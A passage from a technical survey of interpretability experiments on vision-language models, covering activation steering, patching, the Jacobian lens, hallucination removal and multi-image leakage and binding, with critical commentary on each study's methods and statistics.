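Using the same altered picture for both questions, the team subtracted the final position's state under "most" from its state under "this" and averaged the differences over the dataset. Adding the resulting direction to the final position over a window of layers moved, on average, 92.5% of colour answers and 74.6% of size answers from the usual property to the pictured one. Since the picture is the same in both runs, the direction mostly reflects the wording. It seems to control whether the model uses the picture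 or its prior knowledge, and the model still has to find the colour itself.

#### Is the colour missing or ignored?

*Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness* (April 2026) used 493 of the colour pictures to study why models sometimes call a blue banana yellow. Linear probes could decode the pictured colour about a tenth of the way through the language layers, with an AUC above 0.86 in the seven smaller models. The probes' confidence was nearly the same whether the model went on to give the pictured colour or the usual one, so the errors do not seem to come from missing colour information.

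The team then ran each model on the picture of the blue banana and replaced the hidden states at every position in one middle layer with those from a run on a normal yellow banana. In nine models, 60–84% of the answers changed from the pictured colour to the usual one. The team takes this as evidence that the chosen layer determines whether a model answers from the picture or from prior knowledge.

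A simpler explanation of the result is that once every position holds its state from the yellow-banana run, the remaining layers compute exactly what they would for a yellow banana. The model therefore answers "yellow", and the same edit would work at any layer. It also follows that no answer changed in the opposite direction.

Replacing the hidden states of the image tokens alone reproduced 97–101% of the changes in the LLaVA models and DeepSeek-Janus, but 81% in InternVL2-8B and 70% in Qwen2-VL-7B. Replacing those of the text tokens alone changed almost nothing. In Qwen2-VL, the text tokens probably held enough information about the original colour to preserve some answers, but not enough to change an answer by themselves.

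Replacing only the last position changed 0–1% of answers. The layers after the edit could still attend to the image tokens of the blue banana, so they reintroduced the original colour. This limit depends on the depth of the edit, since replacing the last position after the final layer would always be enough.

#### Steering towards the picture

To correct the errors, the team averaged the hidden states over all positions and subtracted the average for normal pictures from the average for altered ones. They then multiplied the difference by α and added it at every position, including the generated words. They tried α from 0 to 3. The table shows each model's result at the best of five layers on 293 new altered pictures.

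| Model | Layer | Accuracy (%) | Errors corrected | Right answers lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 12 | 86.0 → 87.4 | 6 | 2 |
| InternVL2-8B | 3 | 83.6 → 87.0 | 16 | 6 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 6 | 88.4 → 91.8 | 11 | 1 |

These effects are small. If a changed answer were equally likely to be a gain or a loss, a split at least as uneven as LLaVA's would occur by chance 29% of the time, compared with 5% for InternVL2 and below 1% for Qwen2-VL. Choosing the best layer makes a chance gain more likely. In InternVL2, the gain fell from 3.4 points at layer 3 to zero at layer 19. A variant that steers along autoencoder features gained 2.0 to 3.8 points.

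The team reports no comparison with random directions and no test on ordinary pictures. The missing test on ordinary pictures matters more here, because a vector that points towards altered pictures could make a model misname the colour of a normal banana.

In *Arbitration Failure*, steering only the last position had no effect, although Golovanevsky and colleagues succeeded at that position. Their vector came from the final position and encodes a change in the question, which the final position can act on by attending to the picture. The vector in *Arbitration Failure* is an average over the sequence, which is mostly image tokens, and encodes a change in the pictures, so it may have no clear meaning at the final position. Golovanevsky and colleagues also edited a window of layers instead of one.

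### The Jacobian lens

In 2026, Anthropic researchers introduced the Jacobian lens, which takes into account the layers that the logit lens ignores. They describe it in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. It estimates how a small change to a state at layer l affects the states after the last layer L, at the same position t and at all later positions u:

J(l) = average of ∂h(u, L) / ∂h(t, l), over prompts, positions t and positions u ≥ t

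J(l) is a matrix as wide and as high as the hidden state is long. The average runs over 1,000 text prompts, so that it captures what a state tends to make the model write in general and leaves out what it does in one particular sentence. To read a state, the researchers apply this matrix first and then the usual final steps:

P(word) = softmax(W_U · norm(J(l) · h))

Setting J(l) to the identity matrix gives the logit lens. Each row of W_U · J(l) is the lens vector of one vocabulary entry, and an experimenter can use it as d to steer.

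#### Exchanging two words

Lens vectors also allow a more selective edit that exchanges two concepts. Let V be the matrix whose two columns are the lens vectors of "dog" and "cat". The pseudoinverse V⁺ gives the amounts of the two vectors that best fit the state, c = V⁺h. The edit exchanges the two amounts and leaves everything at right angles to the two vectors unchanged:

h′ = h + α · V · (swap(c) − c)

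Suppose the lens vectors are (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0) and the state is (6, 1, 4). With α = 1, the edit swaps the first two numbers, giving (1, 6, 4). With α = 1.5, it overshoots the swap, giving (−1.5, 8.5, 4). The third number, which might represent spotted fur, stays at 4 in both cases.

The researchers told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of an item from a category, such as a sport, and then name it. Replacing the item's lens vector with another item's moved the new item into the five most probable words in 88% of trials. They also split separately measured concept vectors into a part composed of 16 lens vectors, which held only 6–7% of the variance, and a remainder. The lens-vector part succeeded in 59% of trials and the remainder in 5%. This is a strong control because both parts come from the same concept and were scaled to the same length.

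The lens covers only concepts that are a single vocabulary entry, and its results in roughly the first third of the layers are mostly noise. It also approximates all the layers after the one being read with a single linear map.

#### Fitting the lens to image tokens

A lens fitted to text prompts may not suit image tokens. If it were fitted to ordinary image prompts instead, 576 image tokens would outweigh about 20 text tokens in the average. *Probing the "Conscious" Mind* (2026) averages separately over image tokens, text tokens and fixed chat-template tokens, then gives the three averages equal weight. It counts only effects on later text positions, since the model does not output image tokens.

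In the dog-on-grass test on GLM-5.2, the Jacobian lens that Lee and colleagues used gave "dog" from layer 12 of 78.

#### A lamp that is not in the picture

In July 2026, an experimenter applied the Jacobian lens to LLaVA-1.5-7B on 39 photographs from 13 categories. The model answered yes all 39 times it was asked whether there was a lamp in a picture without one, and every time it was asked about a picture with one.

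The hidden states of the image tokens separated the two cases. The experimenter ranked all 32,000 vocabulary entries by their lens scores. Objects in the picture had a median rank of 16, compared with 111 for the lamp that the question wrongly suggested and 430 for absent objects that the question did not mention. The logit lens gave the same order (about 11, 282 and 3,142), so this result doesn't depend on the new method.

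When the question named two objects, such as a lamp and a dog, and asked which was in the picture, the model was right 77 times out of 78, counting "Dalmatian" as a dog. The experimenter asked each question with the options in both orders, so a preference for the first option cannot explain the score. A general preference for "yes" can decide the answer to a yes/no question, where the model must judge whether the evidence for one object is strong enough, but it favours neither object when the model compares two.

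The question came before the image in these tests, so image tokens could attend to the word "lamp". That probably explains the rise from rank 430 to 111, and it may also have contributed to the extreme preference for "yes". On the hardest POPE questions, LLaVA-1.5-7B scored about 79% in the experiments by Li, Ye and colleagues, whereas a model that always answers yes would score 50%. The 39 answers therefore apply only to this prompt and these pictures, and can't be used to estimate how often the model names absent objects.

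#### From dog to cat

The experimenter then swapped "dog" and "cat" at the prompt and image positions and asked for a description. The model described an image of a Dalmatian on grass as a cat with black and white spots on grass. The formula would leave the markings unchanged if the fur pattern lies outside the span of the two lens vectors.

Replacing "car" with "plane" in a picture of a parked white car led the model to describe a plane in the sky with a white car in front of it, although the photograph showed no sky. The edit evidently added a plane's usual surroundings as well, and it did not remove the car. In a photograph of a dog next to a cup, replacing the dog left the cup unchanged.

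At α = 1, the exact exchange, the model's preference between the two animals was about even. It reversed fully only at α between 1.25 and 1.5. If the two lens vectors held all the evidence, an exact exchange would have reversed the preference. The tie suggests they held about half of it, assuming the edit's effect is proportional to α.

Exchanging two words unrelated to the picture at the same strength had no effect, so the result depends on the direction of the edit. When the edit also covered the words the model was writing, the model repeated "cat cat cat" in a loop. The evidence is a handful of example descriptions from one model, without a success rate, and the experimenter did not test whether logit-lens vectors would work as well.

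### Removing an object's direction

Steering can also take a direction out. Jiang, Kachinthaya and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting and Editing Vision-Language Representations to Mitigate Hallucinations*, did this to stop models from naming objects that are not in the picture. Their method, ProjectAway, runs the object's name through the language model as text and takes the hidden state t of its last token. It then edits every image token that has a positive dot product with t:

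h′ = h − α · (h · t / ‖t‖²) · t

With α = 1, the edit removes the state's component along t. For LLaVA-1.5-7B, the team used α = 3.5, which multiplies that component by 1 − 3.5 = −2.5. The state then points away from the word 2.5 times as strongly as it originally pointed toward it.

They tested LLaVA and InstructBLIP, an older model, on 5,000 COCO photographs, removing one mentioned object at a time.

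| Model | Edited layer | Hallucinated objects that disappeared | Real objects that disappeared |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 19 | 86.0% | 6.9% |
| InstructBLIP-7B | 1 | 83.3% | 16.2% |

Jiang and colleagues conclude that image tokens represent hallucinated objects more weakly than real ones. In LLaVA, the result has another possible explanation, because by layer 19 much of the information about real objects has already moved into the text tokens. The InstructBLIP results support their conclusion better, since the edit at its first layer comes before most of that transfer. The main experiments don't test an edit with a random or unrelated direction. The model may mention a hallucinated object when several continuations are about equally likely, and then almost any disturbance of the caption could remove it.

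Editing LLaVA to remove all of a picture's hallucinated objects at once eliminated 72.8% of them. Yet the share of hallucinated objects among all mentioned objects fell only from 14.6% to 11.2%. With only about a quarter of the old hallucinations left, that share should have dropped to roughly 4%, so the edited captions must contain many new ones. In one example, the edited description of four men at a picnic table no longer mentions chairs and a car, but adds several backpacks.

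These tests used human annotations to decide what to remove. A more practical version removed every mentioned object whose highest logit-lens probability across all image tokens and layers was below 0.1. In 500 LLaVA captions, this lowered the number of hallucinated objects from 583 to 444. OPERA, an earlier method that changes how the model selects words, did nearly as well, with 462.

The number of correctly named objects did not fall at the chosen settings, partly because the team discarded settings where it did. At high α the captions became nonsensical and lost both real and hallucinated objects. The scores cover only 80 kinds of object in captions, so they would not reflect damage to answers about colour, number or position.

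### Directions taken from text

Gan and colleagues tested whether vectors from a text-only model can improve answers about pictures. They wrote 20 short sentences for each of four concepts and marked the word that expresses the concept, such as "on" in "The cat is on the table". Using the text-only models that PaliGemma 2 and Idefics3 are built on, they subtracted the average state of the other words from the average state of the marked words. They then added these vectors to the image tokens, the question tokens or both, but never to the output token.

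The layer and strength were chosen on 500–600 questions from CV-Bench, a set of visual questions, and tested on 150 others, so tuning on the test questions did not inflate the scores. On spatial relations, accuracy rose from 76.0% to 83.3% in the smaller PaliGemma 2, from 79.3% to 83.3% in the larger one, and from 73.3% to 80.7% in Idefics3. A gain of 7.3 points is 11 more correct answers out of 150. These vectors improved counting by at most 2.7 points. The best of 30 written instructions, such as a request to pay attention to positions, changed the relation scores by −2 to +2 points.

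The vectors may not work for the reason their names suggest. In the smaller PaliGemma 2, a vector built from attribute words such as "red" and "beautiful" also improved answers about spatial relations, and one built from object names did so to a lesser extent. Gan and colleagues suggest that recognizing objects better helps the model relate them. Alternatively, several directions may improve the model's answers in some general way. The paper does not report the obvious comparison, a random vector of the same length tuned with the same search.

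With the settings fixed on CV-Bench, the vectors improved accuracy by an average of 7.6 points over five other datasets and three models. The largest gain was on CLEVR, which shows rendered scenes of simple shapes. Idefics3's counting accuracy rose from 59.8% to 94.0% there, but only from 66.5% to 68.5% on the harder Super-CLEVR. Without steering, the model had scored lower on the easier set. The vector comes from number words, so it may partly have corrected the form of the answer instead of the count. Reading the wrong answers before and after steering would show whether it did.

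Text-derived directions do not always work on images, as Rajaram and colleagues found with class names in LLaVA-NeXT. But *Do Emotion Concepts Generalize Across Sources, Modalities, and Architectures in Vision-Language Models?* (2026) reports that adding text-derived emotion vectors to Qwen3-VL's image tokens raised the log-probability of the matching emotion by 6.07 (making it about 430 times as probable) on one collection of face photographs and by 4.77 on another. Text-derived emotion vectors also worked on images in InternVL3.5 and Ministral-3.

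The text and image vectors for these emotions had a cosine similarity of only about 0.25, but two random directions in a 4,096-dimensional space typically have a similarity of about 0.016. A small shared part can be enough to steer the model if later layers respond to that part.

Layer depth may explain some of the disagreement. In GLM-5.2, Lee and colleagues measured a cosine similarity of 0.02 between the average image token and the average text token at the input, 0.46 by layer 12 and 0.91 by layer 77. Text directions should therefore fit image tokens better in later layers, but in many models the answer no longer depends much on image tokens by then. Text directions would have to work in the intermediate layers, and the range of those layers differs from model to model.

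### Random directions and damage elsewhere

Adding any large vector disturbs a model, and the disturbance alone can change the answer. *What do VLM-Based Vision-Language Navigation Models Rely on* (2026) controls for this, which several of the studies above do not. It examines a model that guides robots and sometimes writes out its reasoning before it acts. Without steering, the model wrote out its reasoning in only 3% of cases when the surroundings looked unfamiliar. The table shows how often it did so with steering.

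| Vector added | α = 0.5 | α = 1 | α = 2 | α = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difference of averages | 20% | 55% | 90% | 100% |
| Random | 3.0% | 2.7% | 2.6% | 1.6% |

The random vector had almost no effect at any strength, so disturbing the hidden states cannot by itself explain the rise. Whether more reasoning leads the robot to the right place has to be measured separately.

A direction can pass this control and still harm other abilities. In *How Far Can You Steer?*, Raj (2026) tested four text models on seven behaviours and chose the strongest edit that kept the drop on a capability benchmark within a fixed limit. On new data, only 37.5% of the chosen edits still changed the behaviour and stayed within a limit of one percentage point. With a limit of three points, 72.7% did. Some edits that passed still damaged abilities outside the benchmark.

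The side effects of steering are hard to guess from the direction's name. *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (2026) measured how steering each of 67 behaviours in three text models affected the others. Side effects were widespread and often asymmetric. For example, steering towards one behaviour could strengthen a second, while steering towards the second weakened the first. A vector for "rely on the picture" could likewise change how a vision-language model counts or how readily it says yes, which an experimenter would discover only by testing those answers too.

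## Prompts with several images

A prompt can contain several pictures, such as two photographs to compare, or a few labelled examples followed by a new picture. Most of the experiments described so far used one picture. With several, an experimenter also has to work out which picture the information in a hidden state came from, because an image token's hidden state can reflect earlier pictures.

LLaVA-1.5 is a poor choice for experiments on prompts with several images. Hugging Face warns that its developers did not explicitly train it on such prompts and that its answers may be inaccurate. Single-image findings from LLaVA-1.5, such as the layers where image information moves into the text, need retesting on a model trained on multi-image prompts, such as LLaVA-OneVision or Qwen2.5-VL.

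### What each part of the prompt can attend to

In a prompt that consists of an opening text, image A, a label for A, image B and a question, the causal mask determines which parts can attend to which.

| Part | Other parts it can attend to |
|---|---|
| Opening text | none |
| Image A | opening text |
| Label | opening text, image A |
| Image B | opening text, image A, label |
| Question | all of the above |

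Image A's hidden states don't depend on the images that follow it, so editing a later image B should not change them. B's hidden states do depend on A, so replacing A at the input also changes the hidden states of B's tokens in later layers.

In the Qwen models, the position numbers after an image depend on its grid shape, so replacing image A with a picture of a different shape also renumbers image B and the question, even if the token count stays the same.

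If the question comes first, the tokens of both images can attend to it, but the question tokens cannot attend to either image, as with a single picture. *From Vision to Language* used a text-first prompt with videos to test what information the image tokens take from the text. Blocking the image tokens from attending to the text had a weaker and less localised effect than blocking the text from attending to the video, but the unusual order may explain part of the difference.

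### Cross-image leakage

In *Mitigating Cross-Image Information Leakage in Multi-Image Understanding with Large Vision-Language Models*, Park, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested whether models mix up two pictures in the same prompt. They used 500 pairs from VisMin, a collection of pictures with small differences. For one picture in each pair, the model chose between the correct caption, the other picture's caption and a caption that merged the two. In one example, a model correctly chose "yellow tulips" when shown a single picture, but chose "yellow tulips and red roses" when the prompt also included a picture of roses.

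The models usually gave the correct caption a high probability when the prompt contained one picture. Adding a second picture made the merged caption more probable. In Qwen2.5-VL-3B, the probabilities of all three captions then centred near one third, which is chance level. Qwen2.5-VL-7B and Qwen3-VL-8B had the same problem to different degrees.

A model may confuse two images for at least two reasons. Image B's tokens may take in content from image A, or the images may stay distinct while the text positions collect information from the wrong one. A model that fails to identify which image the question is about might also choose a merged caption, because that caption describes the prompt as a whole. The causal mask helps separate these explanations. Image A comes first, so its tokens cannot contain anything from image B, and a wrong answer about A that draws on B must arise at a later position.

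Park and colleagues averaged each image's hidden states after the last layer. The averages for different images were more similar when the model processed the images together than when it processed them separately, which they take as evidence that the images mix. But last-layer states at image positions cannot affect the answer, so the same comparison in the middle layers would be more informative.

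#### Adding noise to all but one image

Their remedy, FOCUS, runs the model once for each of the N images, with noise on all the others, and once with noise on every image. It then combines the word scores:

ℓ_final = Σᵢ (ℓᵢ − α · ℓ_noise)

Here ℓᵢ holds the scores when only image i is clean, ℓ_noise holds the scores when every image has noise, and α sets how much of ℓ_noise to subtract.

FOCUS helped most on tests that require matching pictures to captions. On Winoground, where two captions use the same words in a different order, the score for choosing the right picture rose from 39.75 to 58.50 in Qwen2.5-VL-7B and from 6.25 to 27.25 in InternVL3-2B. The gains were small on broader benchmarks. The average for three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters rose from 64.1% to 65.1% on Mantis-Eval and from 30.1% to 30.5% on MuirBench.

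The test of FOCUS's components is weak evidence that each one helps. Accuracy on the validation questions was 76.19% with the full method, 71.43% without the noise and 61.90% without the subtraction. These percentages match 16, 15 and 13 correct answers out of 21, so the set may have contained as few as 21 questions, and removing the noise may have lowered the score by only one answer.

Separating the images completely does not work either. On MIRB, another multi-image benchmark, Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored 38.2% when it answered for each image alone and then combined its written answers, compared with 50.5% when it received all the images together.

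#### Marker tokens between images

Many models put special tokens before and after each image. Lee, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing Multi-Image Understanding through Delimiter Token Scaling*, found that removing these markers or replacing them with other special tokens lowered accuracy by about 10 points. The tokens of each image attend strongly to their own marker. The attention output at position i is

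a(i) = Σ w(i, d) · v(d), over the markers d, + Σ w(i, j) · v(j), over all other tokens j

An image's tokens all give a high weight to the same marker, so they receive nearly the same added vector, which may work as a tag for that image. In an example with three images, the third image's marker contributed about 15 times as much to that image's tokens as the second marker did, and 30 times as much as the first.

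The team strengthened the tags by multiplying the markers' hidden states by a factor above 1. In Qwen2.5-VL-3B, this cut the third image's attention to the other two by about half and left attention within the image almost unchanged. Accuracy improved by 5.1 points on MuirBench but changed by less than two points in 30 of the 36 combinations of model and benchmark.

The Qwen models normalise a copy of each hidden state before attention, so scaling the state in the residual stream leaves that layer's keys and values unchanged. Enlarging them directly requires scaling after the normalisation.

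### Matching pictures to words

When a question mentions "the second image", the model has to connect the phrase to that image's tokens. Park, Lee and colleagues (*Revealing Multi-View Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models*, 2026) tested this with pairs of photographs of the same scene from different viewpoints. The options for each multiple-choice question were the correct description, a description of the other person or view, and "neither". On questions about a particular view, LLaVA-OneVision-7B chose the other view's description in 99% of its errors. Scores rose substantially when the team replaced the misleading descriptions with ones that fitted neither picture, so the other picture was a source of the errors.

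The team then asked models to describe either the first or the second image while blocking attention between text tokens. Blocking it in the middle layers (13–20 in LLaVA-OneVision) made the models describe the wrong image more often. The instruction's tokens evidently have to exchange information before the model can select the right image. Because the block also stops the final position from attending to the question, the experiment does not show whether the error arises in the question tokens or when the final position attends to them.

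The remedy subtracts the scores of a run with part of this attention blocked. The reported gain of 94.8 points for Qwen2.5-VL-7B is the difference between two sums of ten percentages, and it is measured against a method that scored below the unmodified model. Compared with the unmodified model, the gain averages 6.3 points across the ten percentages.

#### Labelled examples

A few labelled pictures before the question can show a model what task to do, provided it connects each label to its own picture. In *Why Multimodal In-Context Learning Lags Behind?*, Wang and Li (2026) asked models to name the odd one out among several shapes, with examples showing whether colour or shape was the relevant property. With four examples, Qwen2.5-VL-7B answered 63.6% of the questions correctly from pictures and 88.4% when the same scenes were described in words. Without examples, it did slightly better with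 pictures (45.2% against 38.8%), so its difficulty with pictures lies in using the examples.

In the middle layers, each label attended most to the odd object in its own picture, whether or not the final answer was right. The last token barely attended to the labels until the late layers. Wang and Li conclude that the model connects labels to pictures but fails to apply what it has learned to the new picture.

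To test whether this attention matters, they made attention uniform over the image tokens. Accuracy fell from 69.1% to 45.4% in Qwen2.5-VL-7B and to 0% in Gemma-3-27B. A score of zero suggests that the edit disrupted Gemma more generally. If the edit also covered the new picture, even the smaller drop is weak evidence about the labels. Blocking only the attention from each label to its own picture would be a more specific test.

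Some researchers doubt that models use the example pictures much. *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors* (2026) cites several studies in which the benefit of examples came mainly from the text, the prompt's format, or shortcuts such as copying a label or choosing the most common one.

#### How a model might store the connection

Saravanan, Tapaswi and Gandhi (2025), in *Investigating Mechanisms for In-Context Vision Language Binding*, propose that an object's image tokens and the words about it share a binding ID. The hidden state Z of object k would be the sum of a vector for its content and a vector for its ID:

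Z(k) = f(content) + b(k)

Their pictures showed two objects, such as a green sphere and a red cube, and the text said which item "the green object" and "the red object" contained. They replaced the sphere's hidden states with those of a cone from another picture and asked what the cone contained. The model favoured the sphere's item, although the cone's colour did not match the text. The connection between object and item therefore did not depend on the object's shape or colour. However, the objects always stood in the same places, so b(k) may partly encode location.

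Location does serve this purpose in the experiments by Assouel, Campbell and Webb (2025), in *Visual symbolic mechanisms*. They showed Qwen2-VL-7B four objects in a 2 × 2 grid and asked for the colour of one. They then computed the average difference between the attention keys at two locations, and used it to exchange the locations of two objects:

k′(A) = k(A) + D and k′(B) = k(B) − D, where D is the average of k(B) − k(A)

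In layers 21–28, this made the model give the other object's colour in 93–99% of cases.

Both experiments used one picture at a time. With two pictures, an object in each can have the same row and column, so the model cannot tell them apart by location within the picture. The marker tokens or the position numbers might distinguish them. Repeating the key exchange with objects at the same place in two pictures would test whether the model has a separate ID for each picture.

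### Several inputs with a question in between

In most single-image prompts, the question comes last, and image information moves into its tokens. Suharitdamrong, Awais and colleagues (2026), in *From Senses to Decisions*, used attention knockout to trace how information moves through models that process sound and pictures, mainly Qwen2.5-Omni-3B. When a question followed a video, information moved from the video and audio tokens to the question tokens in the middle layers, and from there to the final position.

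They then used prompts with four candidates, a question, a reference and a list of options. For example, the model received pictures of four instruments and had to choose the one that matched a recording. Blocking attention in windows of seven layers revealed two routes:

- Candidates and question → reference → final position
- Candidates → option letters → final position

The question tokens came before the reference and took in almost no information from the candidates, although the attention mask allowed it. Blocking the final position from attending to the wrong candidates made the right answer more probable, so the candidates compete at that position.

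Suharitdamrong and colleagues suggest that information collects in late tokens because the mask lets them attend to everything before them. In their prompts, the reference came late in the sequence and was also the item to be matched. Placing it before the candidates would show whether its position or its role matters.

Knockout experiments usually keep only correct answers, but many of those may also have been guesses. The model scored 38% on matching a picture of an animal to one of four sounds. If it knew a share p of the answers and guessed the rest, then p + (1 − p)/4 = 0.38, so p is about 0.17, and more than half of its correct answers were lucky guesses. It scored 61% on matching a sound to one of four pictures, where the same calculation gives about a fifth.

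The study also gives a reason not to rely on attention maps. In the video prompts, the final position's attention to video tokens rose sharply at layer 31 of 36, but blocking that attention from layer 31 onward left accuracy unchanged at 42.24%. The rise came from a few tokens whose hidden states have very large norms and attract attention regardless of their content.

### A second view of the same picture

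An experimenter can also use a second image block to show a model part of the first picture again. In their study of zooming, Ge and colleagues added a block with the region that held the answer and varied its content one step at a time:

1. The region's image tokens, stored from the first run.
2. The same shrunken pixels, encoded again as a separate picture with about the same number of tokens.
3. The same pixels, enlarged to fill more tokens.
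4. Pixels from the full-resolution photograph.

Only the fourth block contains new detail. The second block corrected 20–27% of the errors that the fourth corrected, compared with the 4–9% reported earlier for stored tokens. The encoder processed the region in the second block without its surroundings, which may explain the difference.

An answer counted as corrected only if the right option was the model's choice and its log-odds were positive:

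log p(right) − log Σ p(wrong) > 0

This requires the right option to be more probable than all the wrong ones combined, which excludes many changes that occur by chance. The added full-resolution crop also turned between 3 and 53 right answers into wrong ones in each combination of model, benchmark and image size.

#### Position numbers and DeepStack features

The stored vectors do not include position numbers, so the language model assigns new ones. Suppose a 16 × 16 image in Qwen2.5-VL starts at number 4, and two marker tokens separate it from the second block. The first image uses row and column numbers 4 to 19, the markers get 20 and 21, and the second block starts at 22. A token in row 9, column 5 of the first image has the numbers (4, 13, 9). If it is the top-left token of the repeated region, its copy gets (22, 22, 22). The copy therefore keeps only the information about its original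 place that the encoder put in the vector.

Ge and colleagues kept the original position numbers by computing them for the whole first prompt and then deleting the background tokens together with their numbers. Renumbering after the deletion would have moved the region. For Qwen3-VL, the stored tokens also needed their DeepStack features, as described earlier. Using the input vectors alone would have made the test underestimate the value of repeating the region.

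The second block can attend to the whole first picture, so the block's content does not stay isolated. When the region's stored tokens were the only image in the prompt, they corrected 6–11 points more errors than a random region's tokens did. When the full picture was also present, they corrected 3–7 points more.

### Adapting the single-image experiments

The list P of image positions covers all the images in the prompt. In LLaVA-1.5, token k of image B is at P[576 + k]. In the Qwen models, each image's token count can be computed from its entry in `image_grid_thw`. An experiment that treats all image tokens as one group cannot show which image an effect comes from.

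Activation patching should therefore replace one image's span at a time. Suppose image A shows a dog, image B shows a cat, and the question is "What animal is in the first image?" The experimenter copies in states from runs with other pictures of the same grid shape:

| States copied in | Span | Answer if the model keeps the images apart |
|---|---|---|
| Horse | image A | horse |
| Horse | image B | dog |
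| Empty kitchen | image B | dog |

The kitchen is the unrelated control. If "horse" becomes more probable after the second edit but not after the third, information from image B has affected an answer about image A. If both edits lower the probability of "dog" equally, the copying itself probably disturbs the model. Salazar and colleagues' restoration score can measure the effect for each span.

The choice of layer matters more with several images than with one. By layer 10, image B's tokens have already attended to image A, so replacing only A's states there leaves traces of the original A in B's states. Replacing A's input vectors and any DeepStack features avoids this. When B's states are copied from one run to another, image A should be the same in both runs, because the copied states also carry information about A. The end marker and label that follow a picture may hold information about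 it too, so each needs its own test.

Attention knockout can help locate leakage. If blocking attention from image B's tokens to image A corrects wrong answers about B, the mixing happens among the image tokens. If the errors remain, the next step is to block attention from the question tokens to A. Questions that compare the images should serve as a control, since blocking attention may remove information that a comparison needs.

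An ablation should replace an image's vectors but keep its positions in the sequence, because deleting the first image's whole block would turn the second image into the first and change what the question refers to. Decoding image B's tokens with the logit lens after two different versions of image A shows which words come from A. For example, if "tulip" appears at B's tokens only when A shows tulips, the word comes from A.
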